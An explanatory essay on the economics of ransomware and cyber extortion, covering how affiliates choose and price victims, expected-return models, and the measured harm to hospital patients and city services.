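# The economics of cyber extortion against hospitals, cities and other critical services, and how AI changes it

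## What is cyber extortion and who takes part in it?

Cyber extortion is the crime of breaking into an organisation's computers and demanding money to restore them or to keep stolen data private. Its best-known tool is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can sell the key. In data-only extortion, criminals copy the files without encrypting them and demand money not to publish the copies. In double extortion, they encrypt the files and also threaten to publish them. Demands range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions, and victims who pay usually do so in cryptocurrency.

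A single attack often involves several criminals who sell services to one another. Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, found ways into company networks and sold that access to other criminals, including a group called Yanluowang, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. His buyers encrypted the data, demanded payment and gave him a share when a victim paid. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he also charged up to $1,000 per network. Of his eight or more confirmed victims, two paid a total of about $1.5 million. A court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison in March 2026.

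### The course of an attack

The criminal first needs a way in, commonly a stolen password, an internet-facing device whose owner has not installed a security update, or a phone call or email that fools an employee. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, found that criminal marketplaces sold most stolen passwords for under $100. An access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the way in, goes through these passwords in bulk. The broker discards those of home users, checks that the rest work, and sets a price after looking up each company's size and value in ordinary business databases. The paper put that price in the thousands of dollars. The average fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ reported by The Record, a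 news site that covers computer crime.

The buyer is usually an affiliate, a criminal who attacks with another group's software and brand in return for a share of the ransom. The affiliate spreads from the first machine to others, looking for the systems the organisation cannot work without and the backups that would let it recover. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly report from a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved this kind of spread, and the same share involved data theft. Spreading increases the criminal's leverage, meaning the loss they can inflict on the victim or spare it. Some attackers get enough leverage without spreading. The Silent Ransom Group, which mostly targets law firms, typically steals data from a single computer. Coveware's *Targeted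 social engineering is en vogue as ransom payment sizes increase* (2025) describes members posing as IT support, copying a lawyer's files in a session that often lasts only minutes, and sending the demand weeks or months later.

The affiliate then steals data, encrypts it, or does both, depending on where the victim is weak. The NCSC observed groups that encrypt the systems of manufacturers and logistics firms, which cannot run without them, but only steal data from law firms and healthcare services, where privacy matters more.

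The victim finds a note, usually with a way to contact the attacker, and bargaining follows. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 attacks on organisations, recorded by the Dutch police and an incident-response firm from 2019 to 2023, and 237 published negotiation transcripts. It divides the bargaining into six decisions: whether the attacker will negotiate, whether the victim answers, whether the attacker offers a discount, how big the discount is, whether the victim pays, and whether the attacker demands more money afterwards. In the transcripts, nobody paid after an exchange of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid after more than a hundred. This is weak evidence that talking leads to paying, because a victim who has already decided to refuse has little reason to write. In the Dutch cases, negotiations that lasted more days ended in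 payment less often.

Of the 481 victims, 119 (about one in four) paid. Most got what they paid for, but three never received a key, eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all, and at least nine faced a further demand. One company paid about €10,000, and the attacker then said that this was the price per server and that the total was roughly €1.3 million. The company had no backups but refused to pay more, and recovery cost it between €2.5 million and €3.5 million.

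Whoever receives the ransom still has to turn it into money they can spend. Laundering services split the payment into smaller transactions and pass them through several cryptocurrency exchanges to hide the trail. Some exchanges are complicit. The NCSC gives the example of SUEX, which the US Treasury has placed under sanctions.

### Who earns what, and when

Most affiliates work with a core group, which writes the software and owns the brand. The affiliate obtains access to the victim's systems and carries out the attack. The NCSC called this arrangement, ransomware-as-a-service, the business model it saw most often. The core group provides a web portal that produces a fresh copy of the software for each victim, and space on a leak site, where the group names victims and publishes stolen data. It often also provides a chat system for negotiating. Until shortly before 2023 the core group kept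 about 45% of the ransom, but competition between groups then pushed its share down.

A core group may not know whom its affiliates are attacking. When an affiliate used LockBit's software to attack Royal Mail, the British postal service, LockBit at first denied responsibility. It changed its account only after working out which affiliate had done it.

Conti, one of the largest groups until 2022, ran its attacks in-house. It supplied most of the access to victims' networks itself, paid most of its operators a salary plus commission, and kept most of the profits. Other extortionists work alone. A seller once offered the source code of a ransomware program called Dharma for as little as $2,000, and a buyer with modest skills could use it without a group. But Coveware found that lone operators were mainly experienced extortionists who had chosen to do a particular job without a brand, and who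 probably worked under brands at other times. They made up 17% of the firm's cases in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), their share was 6%, the same as the largest branded group's.

For the choice of victims, the important fact about this system is that an affiliate earns nothing from a victim who refuses. A broker who sold the access for a flat fee already has the money. The core group has spent little on that particular attack. The affiliate has lost the price of the access and all the labour that followed. If one victim in four pays, as in the Dutch cases, each ransom has to cover three refusals, plus every network where the affiliate never got far enough to make a demand. An affiliate with several networks to choose from should therefore care about the chance of payment as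 much as the size of the ransom, and hardly at all about the victim's fame. (Expected profit per attempt, the quantity an affiliate would want to maximise, depends on both, less the costs.)

SC Media's *Why Ransomware Economics Favor Volume Over Prestige Attacks* argues that being paid on commission steers affiliates towards mid-sized organisations that cannot tolerate downtime, including regional hospitals. This is plausible, but the article provides no payment data to support it. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) provides better evidence. Akira, a group that attacks organisations of any size and generally makes lower demands, collected from a higher share of its victims than average. Groups that attacked only large companies spent more on each attack and collected less often.

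The NCSC concluded that criminals gain most of their access opportunistically, and that the great majority of incidents begin with mass collection of access "that is filtered later" for the most suitable victims. So criminals can gain access to a hospital because it runs old software, then choose to extort it because it looks likely to pay. These two causes call for separate remedies. Coveware likewise attributed the prominence of certain industries in its older cases to outdated systems and small security budgets, but it has seen more deliberate targeting since 2025. One member of Medusa, until then a typical opportunistic group, offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom in return for access through his work computer.

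Core groups worry more than affiliates about police attention to their brand, so many have "terms of service" that forbid attacks on hospitals or critical infrastructure. Some groups vet a victim before supplying the software, and others refuse to work again with an affiliate who breaks the rule. In both cases, the NCSC notes, the rule often takes effect only after the affiliate is inside the network. Qilin, one of the larger groups of recent years, does not appear to share this reluctance. Coveware found that it consistently attacked public bodies, along with vulnerable healthcare and emergency services.

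### From fixed prices to stolen data

Modern ransomware dates from 2013, when the gang behind a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. For the next few years criminals spread such programs widely, mostly locked single computers, and asked everyone for much the same sum. Meurs and colleagues write that demands were mostly fixed until about 2016. They cite an earlier study that traced $16 million in likely payments to 19,750 potential victims, an average of a little over $800 each.

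Criminals earned more by locking a whole organisation's network. British authorities saw them shift towards larger organisations in 2018, and average payments then rose. Coveware (2018) reported an average payment of $5,974 for the third quarter of that year. The average was 13% higher the next quarter, and Coveware (2019) suspected this was because criminals had turned to larger targets. The average was $233,817 in the third quarter of 2020 and $1,130,070 in the second quarter of 2025, about 190 times the figure for the third quarter of 2018.

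That multiple comes from one firm's clients and covers only those who paid, and a few huge payments can inflate it. The median payment in that last quarter was $400,000, and the average has swung widely since. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate the growth. Meurs and colleagues argue that new methods of breaking in cannot explain it, because most attacks still begin with stolen passwords. Instead, the bargaining changed, as criminals learned to judge what a victim could pay, start with a high demand and come down.

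As organisations improved their backups, fewer of them needed to buy a decryption key. Criminals responded by stealing data before encrypting it, so that even a victim with perfect backups had something to lose. Coveware's *Ransomware Demands continue to rise as Data Exfiltration becomes common* (2020) recorded the spread of this practice, known as double extortion, and reported that some criminals were already publishing the data of victims who had paid. It also reported that Maze, a prominent group, had shut down and that its affiliates, who carried out the attacks, had moved to a successor called Egregor.

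Some groups then dropped the encryption and relied on stolen data alone. The clearest record is of CL0P, a group that repeatedly bought or found an unknown flaw in widely used business software and stole data from hundreds of its users at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in early 2021, and close to 20% in another in March 2023. A few months later, CL0P attacked users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and about 2.5% paid. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign, and the 2025 campaign did little better, although the stolen data was often sensitive. These are one firm's estimates from its own cases.

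The payment rate, the share of victims who pay, can mislead on its own. The first campaign hit a little over 100 organisations, so a 25% rate means about 25 to 30 payers. MOVEit hit between 2,000 and 3,000, so a 2.5% rate means 50 to 75. CL0P may well have had more paying victims in the campaign with the far lower rate, because one flaw let it attack so many more organisations. By 2024 even a large number of victims no longer helped, because companies had learned that paying did not remove their legal duty to report a breach and that nobody could check whether the criminals had deleted the data.

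Data-only extortion has still kept growing because it is quick and needs little labour. Coveware described a decisive shift towards it in the third quarter of 2026, but predicted that some groups would go back to simpler, disruptive attacks with steadier income. A return to encryption would be worst for organisations that cannot stop work while they rebuild their systems.

### Critical services

A critical service is one whose interruption quickly harms the public, such as a hospital, an emergency line, a water utility or a local government. When a hospital stops operating, the losses fall on patients, who have no say in whether the hospital pays the ransom, whereas a furniture factory's losses fall mainly on its owners, staff and customers.

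In May 2021 an attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health system, cut staff off from appointment data, and in some cases surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations. Attacks on British local councils disrupted the critical care services that the councils provide. Cases like these have made hospitals and local governments central to public discussion of cyber extortion. According to Coveware, such bodies tolerate little downtime and often lack the staff and money to respond, so even an unsophisticated break-in can do outsized damage, which is a reason to expect more attacks. There is also some evidence that they pay. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's report, state and local governments paid more often than any other sector, though payment rates depend heavily on which victims a survey counts.

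Criminals can harm critical services without intending to attack them. Some groups claim to follow a moral code that spares hospitals, but hospitals depend on suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. The NCSC observes that a criminal who locks the systems of an obscure software or logistics firm cannot know whether a hospital will lose something it needs.

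## How does an extortionist decide whom to attack?

An affiliate who can get into several networks has to compare organisations that differ in how hard they are to break into, how likely they are to pay and how much they can afford. Economists have analysed such choices in a standard way since 1968, when Gary Becker published an essay on crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value they place on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as anyone else but face different benefits and costs.

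An attack is worthwhile to an extortionist if, on average, it brings in more than it costs and more than the attacker could earn in the same hours from another victim or a legal job.

### Expected return

In a single attempt on one organisation, the attacker spends the entry cost, c_e, on researching the target and trying to break in, whether or not the attempt works. With probability s they gain leverage, which takes more than a working password. If they succeed, they also spend the extortion cost, c_m, on negotiating, handling stolen data and laundering. If the victim then pays, which happens with probability p, the attacker keeps R, the ransom after the core group's share and other fees.

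A victim over whom the attacker has leverage is therefore worth pR − c_m on average. (This treats c_m as the same for victims who pay and victims who refuse, which is a simplification, since nobody launders a ransom that never arrives.) The attacker gets this far only a fraction s of the time but spends c_e every time, so:

expected return = s(pR − c_m) − c_e

The attempt is worth making if this is above zero. Adding c_e to both sides, dividing by s and then adding c_m gives the same condition in a more readable form:

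pR > c_m + c_e/s

The left side is the average income from a victim over whom the attacker has leverage. The right side is the cost of extorting that victim plus c_e/s, the entry costs of all the attempts it took to get one. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, c_e/s is twenty times c_e.

An affiliate's R can be well below the ransom because the group takes a share. In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit's management panel and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced the payments and found that 19% to 20% of a ransom typically went to an address belonging to the group, while the rest moved on, probably to the affiliate. If the group takes 20%, an affiliate who extracts $500,000 has an R of about $400,000, minus the cost of turning it into spendable money. Conti's share varied more. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) found that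 the group kept 5% to 40% of a ransom, most often 20%.

### How profitable is an attempt?

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) uses a simpler formula, px − c, where x is the payment, p is the chance that an attempt ends in payment and c is the cost of the attempt. This is the formula above with s and p combined into one probability and c_m set to zero. Galinkin took a success rate of 54% and a payment rate of 56% from industry surveys, so about 30% of attempts would end in payment. The cost came to $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access, and $800 for a loader, a small program that installs other malicious software.

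With those numbers, an attempt is profitable if the average payment is above about $13,900. Galinkin's two estimates of the average payment were $170,404 and $312,493, which imply a profit of about $47,000 or $90,000 per attempt. (The paper gives about $171,000 instead of $90,000 because its calculation leaves out the 54%.) Galinkin concluded that criminals have no reason ever to stop, but acknowledged that the calculation assumes unlimited money and no police.

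In Galinkin's analysis, an attacker's profit depends on the value of payments, the cost of an attack and the probability of payment. Galinkin doubted that anyone could do much about the value, since victims could pay in gift cards if cryptocurrency disappeared, or about the cost, since criminal marketplaces have survived many police operations. That left the probability of payment, which would have to fall from 56% to between 2.5% and 4.6% to remove the profit.

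These results are hard to believe as they stand. An investment of $4,200 that returns $47,000 on average would attract criminals until they ran out of organisations to attack. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, posted 2016) points out that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, which they do not. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that cost is the main limit on attackers, and that it must include the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

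Galinkin's figures probably err in two places. The 54% success rate comes from a Sophos survey, and organisations cannot report attempts they never noticed, so the true rate per attempt must be lower. The $4,200 cost excludes labour, which matters a great deal because the break-even payment rate rises in proportion to the cost. If wages made an attempt ten times as expensive, the profit would disappear at a payment rate of between 25% and 46%, with the other numbers unchanged.

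The best evidence on labour comes from Conti, whose internal chats a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022. Gray and colleagues worked out what 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats were for. Of the $31.2 million in expenses they identified, $21.9 million was salary and $5.4 million mixed salary with reimbursements. One manager's monthly budget listed 81 people at a total of $146,294, or about $1,800 each. Four of them worked as a team on open-source intelligence, which is research using public information. Staff used the chats to ask for their pay, so the traced expenses probably lean towards salaries. Even so, salaries were nearly six times the $3.8 million of pure reimbursements.

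Income can also be much lower than the averages Galinkin used. The LockBit database covers a little over four months from December 2024, when police action had already damaged the group. The payment addresses in its 208 negotiation chats received 6.77 bitcoin, worth about $700,000 at mid-2025 prices, or a little over $3,000 per chat. Affiliates would have kept about four-fifths of that. These figures are for the bottom of the market. The panel labelled 62 of its 75 users as newbies, many victims never replied, and some payments may have gone elsewhere. But an affiliate who had spent $4,200 on each of these victims would have lost money.

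### Four invented victims

The four victims below and their numbers are invented to show the effect of each term. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and c_e is 5 throughout.

| Victim | s | p | R | c_m | Average income, pR | Income needed, c_m + c_e/s | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.10 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 | −1 |
| Regional hospital | 0.05 | 0.4 | 400 | 20 | 160 | 120 | +2 |
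| Manufacturer | 0.05 | 0.3 | 600 | 20 | 180 | 120 | +3 |
| Small clinic | 0.12 | 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 51.7 | −4.76 |

For the hospital, the expected profit per attempt is 0.05 × (0.4 × 400 − 20) − 5 = 2. Over a hundred attempts on similar hospitals, the attacker on average spends 500 on entry, gets leverage five times, spends 100 on those five extortions and receives two payments of 400. The total profit is 200, or 2 per attempt.

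The town is the most likely of the four to pay and is twice as easy to break into as the hospital, but attacking it loses money because the ransom is small. An attacker who broke in more than one time in eight, instead of one in ten, would make a profit. The manufacturer is the most profitable victim even though it refuses to pay 70% of the time. The clinic is the easiest to break into but by far the least profitable. Even an attacker who got in every time would lose 3 per attempt, because the ransom barely covers the cost of extorting it.

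An attack with an average return of +2 can still be very risky. Each attempt on a hospital has a 2% chance of ending in payment, so a hundred attempts have about a 13% chance of producing no payment at all, which would cost the crew at least $500,000. A large group can absorb that loss, but a lone affiliate may not be able to. This is one reason Becker wrote about expected utility rather than expected money. A criminal with small savings could reasonably prefer victims who pay more often, even if the average return is lower.

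### When skilled hours are scarce

Galinkin expected criminals to move to other work long before their profits reached zero. If half as many victims paid, an attempt would return between $21,565 and $43,049. Galinkin compared this with what a software engineer in Europe could earn, but the salary is for a year, so the comparison is valid only for a criminal who makes one attempt a year. Applying Becker's second test requires knowing how many hours an attempt takes.

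Suppose an attempt on the invented hospital or the invented manufacturer takes 50 hours of skilled work on average, and a crew has 1,000 such hours over a few months, enough for 20 attempts. If it attacks only hospitals, it makes $40,000 on average, or $40 an hour. If it attacks only manufacturers, it makes $60,000, or $60 an hour. As long as the crew can find enough manufacturers, it will leave the hospital alone, even though attacking it would be profitable. The hospital is safe here because more profitable victims exist and skilled hours are scarce. A crew with unlimited skilled hours would attack both.

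Ranking by return per hour can also reverse the order in the table. If an attempt on a manufacturer took more than 75 hours, it would return less than $40 an hour and the crew would choose hospitals. So two crews with the same information may sensibly choose different victims, perhaps because one already knows the software hospitals use. Even a crew with spare time has no reason to attack the town or the clinic, because it would expect to lose money on each attempt.

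### Which victims repay individual effort?

The labour an attack requires also determines what kind of victim an attacker should want. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguished attacks that need work on each victim, whose cost doubles when the number of victims doubles, from attacks such as mass email, whose cost hardly grows. Once the infrastructure is in place, ten million phishing emails cost barely more than five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk.

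Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign broke even, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people for the same money, roughly a millionth as many. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a personalised phishing email and 16% for a generic one, but a success rate 4.5 times as high cannot make up for reaching about a million times fewer people.

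An attacker who works on victims one at a time needs victims worth far more than average. Herley argues that finding them requires value to be concentrated in a few victims and visible from outside. Most internet users fail the first condition, which helps explain why careless people mostly escape harm. Organisations meet both conditions much better, because their revenues differ enormously and business databases list those revenues. Herley was writing about individuals, but the argument fits the later shift of ransomware from single computers to whole networks.

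Attackers can see a target's revenue, but not whether attacking it would be profitable. In the later paper, Herley considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to pay off, in a population where one target in 10,000 would be profitable. That attacker needs a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Herley notes that a positive mammogram, after decades of work on the test, is only about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among people without it. If one target in a hundred is profitable, the sign needs to be only about five times as common, so the problem is easier for criminals who extort organisations. They can also avoid it by breaking in first and looking at what they have found.

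### Choosing before and after the break-in

An extortionist first chooses which targets to try, then which break-ins to pursue, and finally how much to demand. At each step, the attacker knows more and has already spent more.

An extortionist choosing whom to try must apply the full condition, pR > c_m + c_e/s, while guessing s, p and R from outside. Black Basta, a group whose internal chats leaked in February 2025, seems to have made such guesses fairly carefully. S-RM (2025), a security consultancy, describes a spreadsheet for tracking victims that probably held financial data, known weaknesses and the contact details of key employees. According to *Inside Black Basta* (2025), an alert from Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for health organisations, the group favoured victims with high revenue and known weaknesses, especially in finance, health and law. These two criteria are stand-ins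 for R and s respectively.

It is less clear how much of this research came before the break-in. Members of the group shared links to company profiles on ZoomInfo, a business database. *Black Basta Leak*, by the threat-intelligence firm KELA, found that at least 11% of the links belonged to companies that later became confirmed victims. On average, those companies appeared on the group's leak site about 75 days after their links first appeared in the chats. The links are only limited evidence that the group chose its targets in advance, because 75 days is also long enough for theft, negotiation and refusal. SecurityWeek reports that the group used the profiles to judge how much to demand, which it could do after breaking in.

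Once an attacker is inside a network, the entry cost is already spent, so continuing is worthwhile whenever pR > c_m. In the invented example, the expected gain from continuing is 140 for a hospital, 160 for a manufacturer, 40 for a town and 2 for the clinic. A crew that would never choose to attack a town would still expect to profit from extorting one if it happened to get into its network.

Criminals collect access to organisations in bulk, as the NCSC described, so looking unattractive from outside does little to protect an organisation whose password is in the collection. The attackers' limited time still gives it some protection. A crew with access to both a manufacturer and a town will work on the manufacturer first, and someone may cut off its access to the town before it gets there. Access that an affiliate has already exploited keeps its value for longer. Castaño and colleagues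 describe a victim that was confused to be negotiating with LockBit after RansomHub had attacked it. The affiliate had changed groups and taken the victim's data along.

### How much to ask

The attacker chooses the demand, R, and p depends on it. A higher demand brings in more from each victim who pays, but fewer victims pay.

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, treated the criminal as a monopolist, the only seller of a key that the victim wants. To estimate demand, they asked 149 people at the University of Kent, mostly students, how much they would pay to recover their files and how much compensation they would want for losing them. On average, people would pay £103 but wanted £719 in compensation. They used the compensation answers to estimate how many people would pay at each price.

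A criminal who had to demand the same amount from everyone would earn the most by demanding about £950. Only about 10% of victims would pay, for an average of £99 per victim. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the average would be only about £60. So a low payment rate can result from a well-chosen price and does not necessarily mean that extortion is failing. The amounts mean little for hospitals or companies, since students were answering hypothetical questions about personal files.

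Criminals can find the most profitable ransom by trial and error, without surveying victims. In an example from the same study, 40% of victims pay $300, and the criminal then tries $350 and sees that 35% pay. Average income rises from $120 to $122.50 per victim, so the criminal has reason to try a higher price. Criminals can earn more by asking different victims for different amounts, which economists call price discrimination. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite GandCrab, a ransomware program that set its demand according to the types of files on the machine and the size of the database. They note that their single-price model suits indiscriminate attacks better than attacks on a chosen university or health trust, where the criminal knows more about what the victim might pay.

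LockBit's affiliates used the files they stole to research what victims could pay. Castaño and colleagues found affiliates telling victims that their insurance contracts could cover the demand. In one case, an affiliate quoted the balance on the victim's bank statements.

Dutch data suggest that such documents are worth more to an extortionist than anything visible from outside. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analysed 382 attacks and modelled the decision to pay separately from the amount. Backups affected whether victims paid. Among those who paid, insured victims paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones, and victims whose data the attackers had stolen paid 4.4 or 5.5 times as much, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. Revenue had a much smaller effect. Each 1% increase went with a 0.12% increase in the ransom, so a company with ten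 times the revenue would pay only about a third more, other things equal.

These estimates are correlations based on no more than 119 victims who paid, and criminals may steal data more often from victims they expect to pay well. If the estimates are roughly right, though, revenue is a weak guide to how much a victim will pay. Better information is on the victim's own computers, which gives criminals another reason to break in first and choose whom to extort afterwards.

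### Rough rules and legal risk

*Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers as making "crude" cost-benefit calculations. They need not work out s(pR − c_m) − c_e, and no leaked chat shows a criminal doing so. The study found that, in attacks reported to the Dutch police, attackers demanded more money when they had put in more effort and when the victim had higher revenue. At the low end of the market, for example, the criminals behind eCh0raix encrypt only one kind of storage device and leave a note with a fixed price, while Conti, at the high end, went through nearly every stage of an elaborate attack and demanded much more.

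Habit and specialisation also affect the choice of victim. One member of Conti mentioned a team that attacked only defence and military companies. A team like that may miss better victims elsewhere, but it doesn't have to learn about a new industry each time. Such rules of thumb will often lead to roughly the same victims as the formula. The most likely source of error is p, which is hard to guess from outside.

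The formula has no term for the risk of arrest, sanctions or the seizure of funds, though criminals do consider these risks. LevelBlue's *Inside Black Basta* reports that the group's members debated the ethical and legal implications of attacking Ascension Health, a large American hospital operator. In Conti's chats, someone who was probably an affiliate defended an attack on a sports treatment centre on the grounds that it had no resuscitation unit and did have insurance. One of the main developers replied that the group did not attack healthcare and told them to leave the centre alone. Yet Conti also attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive, so the rule did little to restrain the group when the victim was large enough.

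LockBit treated Russian victims very differently. Castaño and colleagues found two cases, one involving a Russian organisation and the other a Russian-speaking victim. Both times the affiliates referred the case to the group's administrator, who offered free decryption and blamed an infiltrator for the attack. At least one of the decryption tools did not work. The most likely explanation is that the administrator was afraid of the Russian authorities. No ransom would have been worth the risk of provoking them, whereas attacking a foreign hospital added little to the risk the group already ran.

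Legal risk can be added to the formula as an extra cost. Let q be the chance that a successful extortion leads to a serious loss, such as arrest or the collapse of the group, and let L be the amount of money the crew would find equally bad to lose. The expected return then falls by s × q × L. In the invented example, suppose that successfully extorting the hospital carries a 1% chance of a loss the crew values at $4 million. In thousands of dollars, the reduction is 0.05 × 0.01 × 4,000 = 2, which cancels the hospital's expected return. A manufacturer that attracts no police attention would still return 3.

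In this version, doubling q has the same effect as doubling L. But Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for extortionists, a long sentence does little to deter a crew in a country that will neither prosecute nor extradite it.

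## Why does interrupting a hospital or a city give an extortionist leverage?

A criminal who has locked a hospital's computers is offering to shorten the interruption. The offer is worth only the losses that paying would avoid, which are smaller than the total losses from the attack, because a hospital that buys a working key still has to investigate the break-in and rebuild its systems, and it cannot get back the days it has already lost. The offer's value to managers also depends on how they count patients' losses, which they may weigh differently from the hospital's own.

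### What an hour of downtime costs

*Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by University of Minnesota health researchers McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, estimates that an attack costs an average American general hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue, or 0.66% of a year's total. Such a hospital had revenue of $228 million in 2019, or about $26,000 an hour. Attacked hospitals lost some of their activity for two to three weeks, so the loss averages roughly $3,000 to $4,500 an hour over that period, with the heaviest losses in the first week.

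Hospitals lose only a fraction of their hourly revenue because they keep working on paper. In the first week, visits and admissions fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the department. Revenue from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, fell by 19% to 41%. Medicare sets its own prices and the mix of patients barely changed, so the larger fall in revenue suggests that hospitals did less for each patient. Outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%.

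A loss of $1.5 million is serious for a hospital, since most have profit margins in the low single digits. At a margin of 2%, the average hospital would earn about $4.6 million in a normal year, and the loss would take about a third of that. The estimate also leaves out the cost of investigators and lawyers.

A city has less income to lose, because residents still owe their taxes and fees when the computers come back. It mainly loses staff time. Baltimore had about 7,000 computer users when ransomware hit it in May 2019. If, for illustration, the outage wasted a quarter of their working time and an hour of their work costs $40, the city would lose $70,000 of work every working hour. This loss would not add to the city's spending, because it pays its staff either way, but residents would get slower services.

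Recovery costs do show up in the budget. According to ASIS International's *Cities are the New Ransomware Target*, Baltimore refused a demand for about $100,000 and then spent nearly $18.2 million on restoring its systems and investigating the attack. Atlanta, attacked in March 2018, did not pay about $50,000 and spent roughly $2.6 million. Much of that money probably went on work the cities would have needed even if they had paid. Still, if a working key had saved Baltimore 1% of its recovery costs, it would have saved more than the ransom. Baltimore refused because nobody could guarantee that it would get its data back or that the criminals had not left other malicious software behind. Atlanta may not have been able to pay for long, since the payment page stopped working within days.

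### What happens to patients

Before these attacks, it was not obvious that a few weeks of disruption would kill anyone. Health economists have often found that American hospitals overtreat patients, so a temporary cut in care might have been harmless.

McGlave and colleagues linked Medicare records to 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared patients who were in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack with patients discharged in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those already discharged, so the researchers made the same comparison at unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state and subtracted the difference they found there. The result is the effect of the attack, as long as criminals did not happen to strike when patients were already doing worse. Admissions, revenue and death rates in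 the preceding weeks showed no sign of this.

In the published version of their study, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) found that patients caught by an attack were 1.27 percentage points more likely to die in hospital, an increase of about a third over the average death rate of 3.7%. The increase was 1.40 points when they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison group.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error in the appendix by Neprash and colleagues implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points for the main estimate. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduces the estimate to 1.15 points and weakens the statistical evidence. The working paper's main estimate was only 0.77 points, and it found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients may have been close to death anyway. But every version of the main estimate shows an increase in deaths,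 and the effect was larger, as expected, in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care. The working paper found that deaths rose by 36% to 55% in those attacks, and by 62% to 73% among Black patients.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) examines a much shorter interruption. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, infected British hospitals in 2017, and defenders stopped it in less than a day. It reduced admissions at infected hospitals by about 6%, but the study found no difference in deaths.

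Patients who cannot use the attacked hospital go elsewhere. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined an attack in May 2021 on four hospitals that handled about a quarter of San Diego County's inpatients. They collected data from two emergency departments nearby, for the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after:

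| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The study has no comparison region, and visits stayed high after the attack ended, so part of the increase was probably a general trend. The number of ambulances fell much more clearly after the attack. The departments scanned stroke patients as quickly as before, even though they had twice as many.

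Neprash and colleagues found no detectable increase in deaths overall at neighbouring hospitals. But an average over all patients can hide harm to the few who need treatment within minutes. A review of 59 studies by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cites research on people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. Among patients taken to hospitals near an attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Since 4.5% is about one in 22, the lower figure may rest on very few patients.

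Rural patients have fewer other hospitals to turn to. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times as far from an attacked rural hospital as from an attacked urban one. Emergency visits fell by 10% at rural hospitals and 19% at urban ones, perhaps because rural patients had nowhere else to go. Nobody yet knows the long-run effects on these hospitals. According to McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, the first study of that question received funding in July 2026.

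### Private loss and public loss

Straw and colleagues report that the attacks of 2016 to 2021 killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients, or about 0.45 per attacked hospital. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million, the deaths cost the public about $4.5 million per hospital, three times the revenue the hospital lost. The gap could be wider, because the count excludes most younger patients and all nonfatal injuries, or narrower, because many of those who died were old and very ill.

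Some of an attacked hospital's private loss costs society little. McGlave and colleagues found that total emergency visits in the area did not fall, so neighbouring hospitals treated the displaced patients and collected the fees.

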